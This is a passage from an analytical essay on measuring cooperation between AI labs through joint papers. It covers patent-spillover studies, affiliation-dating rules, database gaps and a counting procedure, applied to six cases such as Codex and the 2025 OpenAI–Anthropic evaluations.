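The nearest precedent is economists' research on patents. Patents cite earlier inventions, and in 1993 Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson showed that American patents disproportionately cited others from the same state or metropolitan area. Many economists took this as evidence that knowledge spills over to nearby firms. In *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks* (2009), Breschi and Lissoni asked how much of the effect came from inventors who had worked for more than one firm and from the people they had worked with.

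Breschi and Lissoni (2009) studied European patent applications by American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. After they controlled for inventors' moves and the resulting network of co-inventors, the remaining effect of geographic proximity on the spread of knowledge was "greatly reduced". Their explanation was that inventors who change firms rarely relocate, so most of their past collaborators are nearby too.

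An earlier study of Italian inventors by Breschi and Lissoni (2005), *“Cross-Firm” Inventors and Social Networks*, shows how such a separation works. They began with 366 patents filed between 1987 and 1989 and counted only citations from other Italian organisations, of which there were 483 by the end of 1996. They matched each citing patent with a control, a patent of the same technical class and year that did not cite the original. If citing patents came from the same place as the original more often than the controls did, the excess was the local effect. The controls matter because firms in one industry often cluster in one city, so even unrelated patents would often come from the same place.

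Breschi and Lissoni then built a network from the patent records of 21,526 inventors, joining any two who had signed the same patent. For each citation, the network included only patents from earlier years. Two patents had a personal connection if the same inventor had signed both, and a social connection if a chain of co-inventors linked the two teams. They removed the personally connected patents first, then the socially connected ones, and repeated the comparison each time. Whenever they dropped a citing patent or its control, they dropped the other too.

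The table gives the share of citing patents from the same place as the original, followed by the share of controls.

| Same place as the original | All patents | Without personal connections | Without personal or social connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 25.1% / 17.4% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 10.9% |
| Province | 38.7% / 29.8% | 27.8% / 25.8% | 21.8% / 22.7% |
| Region | 53.8% / 40.6% | 46.1% / 37.8% | 40.2% / 33.8% |

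Removing inventors who had signed both patents eliminated the city effect. It reduced the province effect to two percentage points, which could not be distinguished from chance, and removing chains of co-inventors as well eliminated that remainder. The regional effect fell from 13.2 percentage points to 8.3 after the first removal and 6.4 after the second, so about half of it remained, with borderline statistical significance.

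About 15% of the inventors had patented for more than one organisation, and roughly nine in ten of those who had worked for exactly two never changed city. Being in the same city therefore still mattered, because it made certain moves more likely. This resembles the second reading of the 200 pairs, in which joint papers led to moves and the moves spread the practice. Someone in Milan who wants to know whether living there helps her learn what other firms know would get the wrong answer if she excluded everyone who changed jobs in the city.

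The same figures show how much evidence a study of knowledge flow would lose by deleting movers. The same inventor had signed both patents in 76 of the 483 citations, or 16%, compared with 17 of the controls. Breschi and Lissoni didn't regard these 76 as mistakes, but they doubted that all of them were spillovers, since an inventor may keep what she knows to herself and sell it to one employer after another. However, none of these inventors produced both patents with exactly the same team, so their new colleagues probably learned something from them.

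If Anthropic pays Carla more because of what she learned at OpenAI, it has paid for at least some of that knowledge, though the money goes to her and not to OpenAI, which funded the experiments. A count of moves can show that knowledge could have spread, but not whether the new employer got it cheaply.

### Later tests of the patent result

Italy is a small test case, and nearly half of the 366 original patents came from Lombardy, so a few well-connected inventors could have had a large influence on the result. A 2006 working paper by Breschi and Lissoni, *Mobility of inventors and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, reported the same pattern among American inventors. Thompson and Fox-Kean had argued that the technical classes in the 1993 test were too broad and could produce a false local effect. Breschi and Lissoni replied in the paper that closeness in technology, like closeness in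 space, is partly a stand-in for how well inventors know each other.

In *The geography of knowledge spillovers*, Breschi, Lenzi and colleagues (2010) extended the work to inventors who had relocated. They found that networks carried knowledge to the places where these inventors used to live as well as to their current ones, which fits the backward flow that Agrawal and colleagues estimated.

Diemer and Regan (2022), in *No inventor is an island*, measured informal ties by the number of Facebook friendships between American regions, and compared citations that inventors had made with those that patent examiners had added. In the working-paper version, they conclude that informal ties and professional networks entirely explain the effect of geographical closeness, whereas in the 2009 result some of the effect remained. But friendships between regions are a rough measure, since they don't show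 whether the inventors themselves were friends.

Patent records also miss many moves. Lenzi (2009), in *Patterns and determinants of skilled workers' mobility*, surveyed Italian inventors and found that their patents rarely reflected their careers. An inventor who patents at one firm and never patents at the next appears not to have moved. Some of the regional effect that Breschi and Lissoni could not explain may therefore come from moves missing from the patent records.

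Missing moves would distort a study of labs in a similar way. Suppose that in the 200-pair example the records show moves for only 50 of the 100 pairs that had them, and that these 50 are typical. The other 50 are counted in the "no moves" group, which now has 150 pairs. In that group, 28 of the 60 pairs with joint papers share the practice (47%), compared with 22 of the 90 without (24%). Controlling for every recorded move therefore reduces the false gap only from 24 points to 22.

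Citations are a doubtful record of who learned from whom. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues point out that the citations on a patent's front page often reflect legal requirements. They argue that citations in the body of the text are more likely to come from the inventors, and find that these are more local and more often refer to the inventors' own work. If so, front-page citations may understate both the local effect and movers' part in it.

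### Researchers with two employers

Some bibliometricians would object to treating researchers who move between labs as a source of error in measuring institutional cooperation, because they consider a shared researcher an institutional link. A university and a hospital that employ the same doctor have usually agreed to share her, so on this view even a paper she writes alone can be a product of cooperation between them.

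Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research*, studied papers published from 2013 to 2023 and recorded a link between two Austrian organisations whenever an author listed both on the same paper. About 25% of the papers (21,042 of 83,960) had at least one author with several affiliations. A counting method that ignored these authors would miss a good deal of contact between institutions.

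But Schlager and colleagues also built a second network that kept a link only if the same author listed the same two organisations again at least two years later. They did this partly to remove brief job transitions, short visits and sabbaticals. The filter reduced the number of links from 44,298 to 29,881.

Carla's link would almost certainly be among those removed. If she lists both OpenAI and Anthropic on her February paper, the full network records a link, but she is unlikely to list both again two years later. If the counter read the printed affiliations literally, the Codex authors would not appear even in the full network, because each has only one. So the Austrian method supports counting people who belong to two institutions at once, but gives little support to counting someone who left one for the other.

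It is more useful for cases such as Paul Christiano's in 2016, when he was studying at Berkeley and also working at OpenAI. The filter might still remove him, because he joined OpenAI full-time the following January. Schlager and colleagues accept that the filter drops some genuine but short-lived links. A six-month secondment between two labs would be clear evidence of cooperation, but it would fail a two-year test.

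Labs are also companies, and the Austrian companies shared few researchers with one another. The estimates imply that two companies had about 58% as many links as two organisations of different types with the same output and travel time between them. In the filtered network, the figure was about 23%. Schlager and colleagues suggest that contracts and confidentiality may partly explain this. Rival AI labs have even more to protect, so it would be very unusual for two of them to share a researcher for years.

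In a looser version of the argument, a lab that hires dozens of people from a rival has a relationship with it even without a formal agreement, because the two labs will have habits and friends in common. That seems right as a description of contact between their staff, but it is a very loose use of the word "cooperation". DeepMind reportedly pays some leavers to stay away from competitors for months, which suggests that it does not regard such moves as joint work.

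### The cost of excluding everyone with a shared past

One way to correct for researcher moves is to exclude every pair of authors who once had the same employer. This removes papers by former colleagues, but it also removes cooperation that labs agreed to, because a lab may well choose someone who already knows the other side to run a joint project. A strict enough rule could even exclude OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models, because so many of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

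Suppose a small field has 100 joint papers, 20 of which labs formally agreed to. If former colleagues wrote 15 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80, excluding their papers leaves five agreed papers and 20 others. This discards three quarters of the data, yet the agreed share is still 20%. Exclusion helps only if former colleagues are more common on the informal papers. If they wrote ten of the agreed papers and 72 of the others, excluding their papers raises the agreed share to 56% but still discards half of the real cooperation.

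If a paper is excluded whenever one cross-lab pair of authors has shared an employer, papers with long author lists are more likely to be excluded. Ten authors from each of two labs make 100 cross-lab pairs. If each pair has a 3% chance of having shared an employer, and the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one pair has. The rule would therefore exclude nearly all the large joint projects, which are the hardest to carry out without the labs' consent.

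The exclusion must also count only jobs held by the time of the joint work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* linked Google and OpenAI through three pairs of coauthors. Excluding every pair with an employer in common, based on their full careers to date, would remove two of the three, because Amodei and Chris Olah worked with Schulman at OpenAI only after the paper.

Widening the test from shared employers to chains of acquaintances would remove still more. In the Italian patent data, the largest connected group grew from 164 inventors to 3,449 in nine years, partly because Breschi and Lissoni had to assume that ties never lapse. In a field as small as AI safety, such a group might soon include almost everyone. Breschi and Lissoni also report that inventors more than four steps apart were no more likely to cite each other's patents than unconnected inventors, so a distant link is a poor reason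 to exclude anyone.

Comparing pairs of labs within two groups, those with moves and those without, avoids some of this loss. In the 200-pair example, excluding every pair with moves would discard 80 of the 100 pairs that have joint papers, while comparing within the groups keeps all 100. But this requires some pairs of labs with no moves between them, and there may be none among the largest labs. The best available comparison might then be between pairs with many moves and pairs with few, which would leave some of the confounding.

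## Which date should decide an author's affiliation

Using joint papers to find out whether labs cooperate requires knowing where each author worked during the research. Few papers state this, so most people use the author's employer at a later date that is easier to look up. The later the date, the more job moves affect the count.

### Four dating rules

The crudest rule uses each author's current employer, as people do when they collect papers from a lab's present staff list. Suppose ten people at one lab finished a paper five years ago, and 6% of authors move to another listed lab each year, as assumed earlier. There is about a 95% chance that at least one of the ten has moved by now, so the rule would probably count the paper as joint. The rule can also hide real joint work, and its results keep changing as authors move, as with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

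Another rule uses each author's employer when a journal or conference publishes the paper. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), a study of how varied AI research is, looked up preprints by title in a large database and took each author's institution "as of the time of publication". Peer review delays publication (by ten months for OpenAI's sparse-autoencoder paper), which gives more authors time to move. The rule also gives no date for papers that stay preprints, as Codex and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* apparently did.

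Even "publication date" can mean two different dates. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, with Scopus, a commercial one. OpenAlex generally records the earliest year a paper was available, while Scopus records the year of formal issue. Lovakov and Sterligov looked closely at 67 combinations of institution and journal where the databases differed a lot. Differences in the recorded year or journal explained 577 of the 1,645 cases in which only OpenAlex credited an institution with a paper.

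The affiliation printed on the first public version is a better choice than either of these. It usually errs on carried-over papers, and by how much depends on whether researchers who move list their old or new employer. But the date is early, and two people working from the same saved file should get the same count.

The author's employer during the project window comes closest to what a study of cooperation needs. But someone has to estimate the window, and an author can have two employers within it. Carla spent 12 months of her project at OpenAI and the last month at Anthropic. If any time at a lab during the window counts, her paper becomes cross-lab because she corrected a figure in her new job. Assigning each author to the lab where she spent most of the window counts Carla's paper correctly. But if someone moves seven months into a year-long project and keeps working on it with her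 old colleagues, this rule leaves out five months of real work between two labs.

The majority test gives the right answer for Codex, but only narrowly. Dario Amodei was at OpenAI for about seven of the roughly 13 months between the data collection and the paper's release. The note about where he did the work is much stronger evidence than the count of months.

The project window should therefore decide the main count, with the first-version count printed next to it because anyone can repeat it.

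### What a title page can leave out

Notes on the title page are the best public evidence of where an author did the work, but most papers have none, and some omit an author's affiliation altogether. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) lists Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, but gives only a Gmail address for Tom Brown.

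A program that reads this title page counts two authors at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, which makes six links between the labs. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), also places Brown at OpenAI, which raises the total to nine. The program therefore misses a third of the links, even though both labs publicised the paper.

E-mail addresses, which some programs use to fill such gaps, would not help. The three DeepMind authors all have google.com addresses, so a program might assign them to Google. It might also assign Brown to Google because Brown has a Gmail address, and Google runs Gmail.

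The version matters as well. The preprint's fourth version dates from February 2023, more than five years after the first. Its abstract reports human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, while the abstract of the conference version by Christiano and colleagues gives about 0.1%. The authors could have revised an affiliation too, so a counter who wants the 2017 title page needs the 2017 file.

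### Gaps in the databases

Most large counts take affiliations from a database because reading thousands of title pages would take too long. The preprint server arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, has an affiliation field, but *MAIR* (2021), a study of papers on explainable AI, found that the field was optional and filled in too rarely to use.

OpenAlex collects affiliation text from publishers and web pages, then tries to match it to a list of known institutions. Both steps can fail. According to *Beyond openness* (2025), 68% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex have affiliation text but only 44% have a linked institution, so more than a third of the articles with text got no match. Coverage is far better in biomedicine. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) used about two million articles from PubMed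 Central, an archive of medical papers, and institutions were missing for only 2.8% of first authors.

AI preprints look more like the Chinese articles than the medical ones. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tried to sort preprints in arXiv's AI category into academic, industrial and mixed. They looked up each paper in OpenAlex and, if that failed, used its web version. A language model then classified the institutions, with the authors' e-mail domains as a fallback. Even so, 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 (nearly 37%) remained unclassified, up from 32% in 2021.

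Maganur and Kejriwal also took 50 of the unclassified papers from each year and managed to sort them by hand, so a human reader could find what the programs had missed.

Missing affiliations can also affect a trend. In the hand-checked samples, ten of the 50 papers from 2024 were mixed, and 15 of the 50 from 2025. When Maganur and Kejriwal applied these shares to all the unclassified papers, the estimated growth in mixed papers between 2024 and 2025 rose from 16% to 48%. If the 2025 sample had also contained ten mixed papers, growth would have been about 28%. The five extra papers therefore add about 20 percentage points, and a difference that small between two samples of 50 could easily be chance. These figures concern companies and universities, but a count of links between labs based on the same data would be missing the same affiliations.

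Lovakov and Sterligov found a smaller shortfall in established journals. For 200 German institutions, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions than Scopus. The gap hardly matters for ranking institutions, since the two databases put them in almost the same order. It matters more for counting joint papers, because a paper by two institutions looks like the work of a single institution if one link is missing. If each link had a 6.8% chance of being missing, independently of the others, about 13% of papers by two institutions would lose at least one link.

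Many of the missing links came from physics journals that publish papers by very large teams, and *Physics Letters B* alone lost 53% of its links. If long author lists cause the same problem in AI, the database would be least reliable for the papers with the most authors who could have moved. OpenAlex also listed only 91 items from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* for 2020 to 2025, compared with 2,022 in Scopus.

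Some affiliations are wrong rather than missing. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, cites a test by Bordignon in which 24% of the documents retrieved for a French engineering school belonged to other institutions. It adds that author profiles often list dozens of affiliations, many at places where the person never worked. Anyone who used these profiles as job histories when counting joint papers would find a shared employer for almost any two authors.

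Extracting affiliations directly from the PDFs avoids relying on the database, but errors can still occur. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this for two leading AI conferences and acknowledges that its extraction software can omit information even when used carefully.

### How long a move stays invisible

A program can also reconstruct careers from the affiliations on a person's papers, but it will usually date the moves late. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the careers of nearly 16 million authors this way. It notes that publication delays make a move appear later than it happened, and that its data gave only the year. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (Aref, Zagheni and West, 2019) gives a similar warning about researchers who had published from at least three countries.

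Neither study gives a typical delay in months, and the delay partly depends on which affiliation authors list. Suppose someone publishes a paper every six months. If she lists her new employer straight away, her next paper will show the move after three months on average. If she lists the lab where she did the work, and her projects take nine months, no paper can show the move for at least nine months. A program that dates moves by printed affiliations will therefore date hers later if she follows the place-of-work rule.

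People who publish little are even harder to follow. Almost 75% of the authors with any articles or reviews in the eight-year data had only one or two. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Scientific mobility indicators in practice* that, for years without papers, analysts could assume the person stayed at the last known affiliation. This fills the gaps, but it dates any move made during a gap to the next paper.

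Some moves are missing from the data because programs that decide which papers belong to the same person use a stable affiliation as one of their clues. When a researcher changes employer, the program may split her papers between two apparent people, neither of whom appears to have moved. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues therefore think their figures are more likely to understate mobility than to overstate it.

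### Records of employment

Dated job histories avoid part of this delay. ORCID is a registry that gives researchers a permanent number and lets them list their jobs and degrees with dates. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues discuss a comparison in which ORCID data showed a higher share of people moving than their publications did. But researchers enter much of the information themselves, and staff at a company may have little reason to keep it current. An old entry without an end date doesn't show that the person still works there.

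OpenReview, the website where NeurIPS and other large conferences run their peer review, may be more useful for AI. Its user profiles include a career history with each employer's web domain and the years the job started and ended. Conferences use these histories to find conflicts of interest, so that people don't review their colleagues' work.

The software collects the domains from the recent jobs of each author and possible reviewer, going back as many years as the conference chooses. If an author and a reviewer share a domain, the software marks a conflict and the reviewer doesn't get the paper. It can also take account of advisers, relatives and recent co-authors.

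Suppose Carla left OpenAI in 2025 and Ana still works there. If a conference looks back three years, Carla can't review Ana's paper in 2026, because openai.com appears in both histories. By 2030 she could, unless they had recently written a paper together or had another declared tie.

Employment histories are more useful than conflict-of-interest marks for counting joint papers. A shared domain doesn't mean that two people worked there at the same time, let alone met. Conferences also disregard old jobs because they use the marks only to keep reviews fair, but someone sorting joint papers would want to know about a shared employer from ten years ago.

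Employment histories that list only years are also too coarse for some careers. A yearly history would give John Schulman two employers in 2024 and two in 2025, so it wouldn't show where he worked when a paper came out in either year. Users can change their profiles, so anyone counting joint papers should save a dated copy.

LinkedIn profiles usually give months, and personal websites or news reports can narrow a move down to days. But the day someone announces a move may not be her last day at work, and the next job may start much later. Nicholas Carlini's announcement that he was leaving Google DeepMind, for example, leaves some doubt about his first day at Anthropic. A non-compete clause can also put months between two jobs. It is safer to record the end of one job and the start of the next separately, using date ranges if necessary.

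### Two jobs at once

Some authors have two employers without having moved. In *Towards a Global Scientific Brain*, Sugimoto, Robinson-Garcia and Costas (2016) distinguish holding two posts at once from moving between them. To reduce errors, they kept only each researcher's two most common affiliations. This is reasonable for a study of science worldwide, but it could easily drop an AI lab where a researcher spent six months.

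Aref and colleagues used only the main affiliation, which they concede doesn't always show where a researcher is. This method would omit Christiano's work at OpenAI in 2016. The history should list both of his posts, and whoever does the counting can use the main one for the main count and report the other total beside it.

A paper shouldn't count as joint only because one author holds posts at two labs. If the labs have agreed to share her, the agreement is evidence of cooperation whether or not she publishes, and anyone counting joint papers should list it with other agreements.

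### When the lab changes and the author does not

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which it had owned since 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Hundreds of researchers got a new affiliation without changing jobs.

If the two units count as separate labs until the merger, their joint papers stop counting as cross-lab in spring 2023, even though the researchers may be working together more than before. A paper that people from both units started in January 2023 and released in June would be cross-lab by the project window but internal by the title page. Using the later date would therefore leave out a cross-lab link, whereas it adds one in the case of Codex.

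Counting Google as one company throughout avoids this break. It is the better choice for studying cooperation between competitors, because one parent company could tell both units to work together. A study of how research groups combine would need to keep the units separate. Delaney and colleagues' cut-off at the merger suits a study of what one lab publishes, but it would make links between labs hard to interpret over a long period.

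Listings can also use old lab names. The 2025 listing of *The Attacker Moves Second* still lists one author at Brain. If a program counted Brain as a separate lab, that author would appear to be collaborating with a competitor at DeepMind.

Databases group organisations in different ways too. Lovakov and Sterligov describe a German biodiversity centre that could count towards a university in Scopus but was a separate organisation in OpenAlex. In their closer check, such differences explained about 10% of the links that only Scopus counted and 20% of those that only OpenAlex counted. OpenAlex takes its groupings from an outside registry, so a change to the registry can alter the count for old papers. Anyone counting joint papers should therefore save each affiliation exactly as printed and keep a separate, dated list of which names belong to which lab.

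### A procedure for counting

The following steps combine these records for readers who want to know whether people at different labs worked together and whether the labs were involved.

1. Save the first public version of the paper with its footnotes, acknowledgements and statement of contributions. Save later versions separately.
2. Build a dated job history for each author, using two independent records where possible. Include simultaneous posts. Decide how to treat mergers before starting to count.
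3. Estimate the project window from dated traces in the paper, such as when the authors collected data, when the models and tools they used came out, and the latest work they cite.
4. Assign each author the lab where she worked during the window. If a note states where she did the work, use the note even if the dates suggest another lab.
5. Count the paper as cross-lab only if at least two authors worked on it while they were at different labs.
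6. Flag each cross-lab pair that shared an employer before the work began, but keep the pair in the count.
7. Look for agreements, announcements, shared computing power and other resources from the labs. Include projects that the labs published as separate reports.
8. Report the count by first version and by project window, and repeat it with several assumed publication lags. If the evidence supports more than one answer for a paper, class it as undecided.

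The dated traces in step 3 usually set limits rather than give exact dates. Christiano and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments with OpenAI Gym, a toolkit they cite to 2016, so those experiments can't have begun much before that year. They also cite work from 2017, so someone was still working on the text then, though not necessarily every author. Amodei had joined OpenAI by about July 2016, so most of the possible window falls after his move.

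For many papers, the release date will be the best available evidence of timing. In step 8, the counter assumes a lag of some months between the work and the release, and uses the authors' employers at the earlier date. For Codex, a lag of zero gives 212 links between OpenAI and Anthropic if the notes are ignored, and a lag of a year gives none. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, a lag of zero gives 20 links between labs, and a lag of a year gives eight if Milad Nasr was still at Google and Kai Yuanqing Xiao was already at OpenAI in October 2024.

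An assumed lag can also remove a real link. OpenAI did not exist a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, so a one-year lag would leave the paper with no links between labs. Evidence about the particular paper should always replace an assumed lag.

### Six cases

The 2017 paper is the easiest to classify, because both labs described it as joint work. Leike, Martic and Legg called it the first results of DeepMind's collaboration with OpenAI on technical safety research, and described the project as "part of an ongoing collaboration". A day later, OpenAI wrote in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that it had developed the algorithm "in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team". These announcements are stronger evidence of joint work than those for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because they describe a continuing project and an algorithm that the two groups had built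 and tested. Neither 2017 announcement mentions a contract or a shared budget, however, so it remains unknown what formal arrangement, if any, the labs had.

The 2017 authors include former colleagues only if the counter treats Google as one employer. In that case, Amodei's three links to DeepMind are flagged because he had worked at Google Brain. Flagging them would overstate the connection, since Brain and DeepMind were different units, although Amodei and colleagues had earlier thanked Legg for feedback on the 2016 paper.

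The last case has no joint paper. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the tests. They published their findings in separate reports in August. A count of joint papers would leave out this exercise whatever date it used, even though the two competitors had agreed to it and given each other access to their models.

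*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites OpenAI's report as an example of safety testing between labs. It lists other ways labs could work together directly, including reporting incidents to each other, pooling computing power, setting standards and agreeing to pause development. None of these has to produce a paper with authors from both labs. Felstead also notes that very little is public about how Frontier Model Forum members share information. Even a careful search in step 7 will therefore miss some cooperation.

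The table shows the procedure applied to all six cases. A link is a pair of authors at different labs. Google counts as one lab, and Christiano's 2016 work counts under Berkeley.

| Work | Links as printed | Links by project window | Shared past employer | Sign that the labs took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 3 | 3 | None found | Both labs announced a collaboration | New-tie paper; institutional cooperation, probably light |
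| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 6 | 9 | Amodei and the DeepMind authors, through Google | Both labs announced a collaboration | Cross-lab, with new ties and possibly some old ones; institutional cooperation |
| Codex, 2021 | 212 | 0 | Yes, OpenAI | None found | Carried-over paper; not cross-lab |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0 | 0 | Yes, OpenAI | None found | Carried-over paper; not cross-lab |
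| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | 20 | 8 to 20 | Yes for many pairs, through Google | None found | Cross-lab; probably a former-colleague paper, but the type is undecided |
| OpenAI–Anthropic evaluations, 2025 | No joint paper | No joint paper | Yes for many staff, through OpenAI | Announcements and access to each other's models | Institutional cooperation that a paper count misses |

Four of the five papers are cross-lab if we use the affiliations on the title pages, and Codex accounts for 212 of their 241 links. Three are cross-lab if we use affiliations during the project window, with between 20 and 32 links. Counting institutional cooperation also gives three cases, but the 2025 evaluations replace *The Attacker Moves Second*. These six cases were chosen because they show different problems, so the proportions can't be generalized to other AI papers.

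Xiao's eight links to the Google authors make up the minimum count for *The Attacker Moves Second*, so only the paper's type is undecided.

### What it costs and who has to judge

The procedure is slow. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to build one author's job history, 30 minutes to estimate the project window and 20 minutes to look for announcements. A ten-author paper then takes two and a half hours. The earlier example had 296 apparent joint papers among 1,000, and checking all 296 would take 740 hours, or more than 18 working weeks. The real figure should be lower, because the same people write many of the papers and each job history only has to be built once.

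Checking only the papers that look joint would save time, but it would miss real joint work that a later move has hidden. To estimate how much, the counter can check a sample of the other 704 papers. If a sample of 100 contains no hidden joint papers, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, or 21 papers, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is a lot when only 50 papers in the example are truly joint. A sample of 300 with none would lower the upper limit to about seven.

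A quicker version could start with the papers that affect the result most. Reading the notes on Codex takes a few minutes and removes 212 links, while researching Christiano's working arrangements in 2016 takes an afternoon and changes the count by three.

Even with more time, someone has to decide how much work an author must do after moving to count as a participant from her new lab. Correcting a figure seems too little and running a new experiment seems enough, but rewriting half the paper could go either way. Contribution statements help if they give dates, which they rarely do. Authors write "work done at" notes themselves, and an author might use one because her new employer wants no connection with the paper. Overruling such a note would take good evidence, such as an experiment that only she could have run and that used a model released after she left her old lab.

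Two people can classify the same papers separately and compare their answers before discussing them. If they disagree about a fifth of the papers, readers should know that before they see a trend of 10%. Readers should also see the count as a range when some papers are undecided. If 40 papers are clearly cross-lab and 25 might be, the count is between 40 and 65. Counting all or none of the 25 would make the result look more certain than the records support. This would probably affect recent papers most, because their authors' latest moves may not be public yet.
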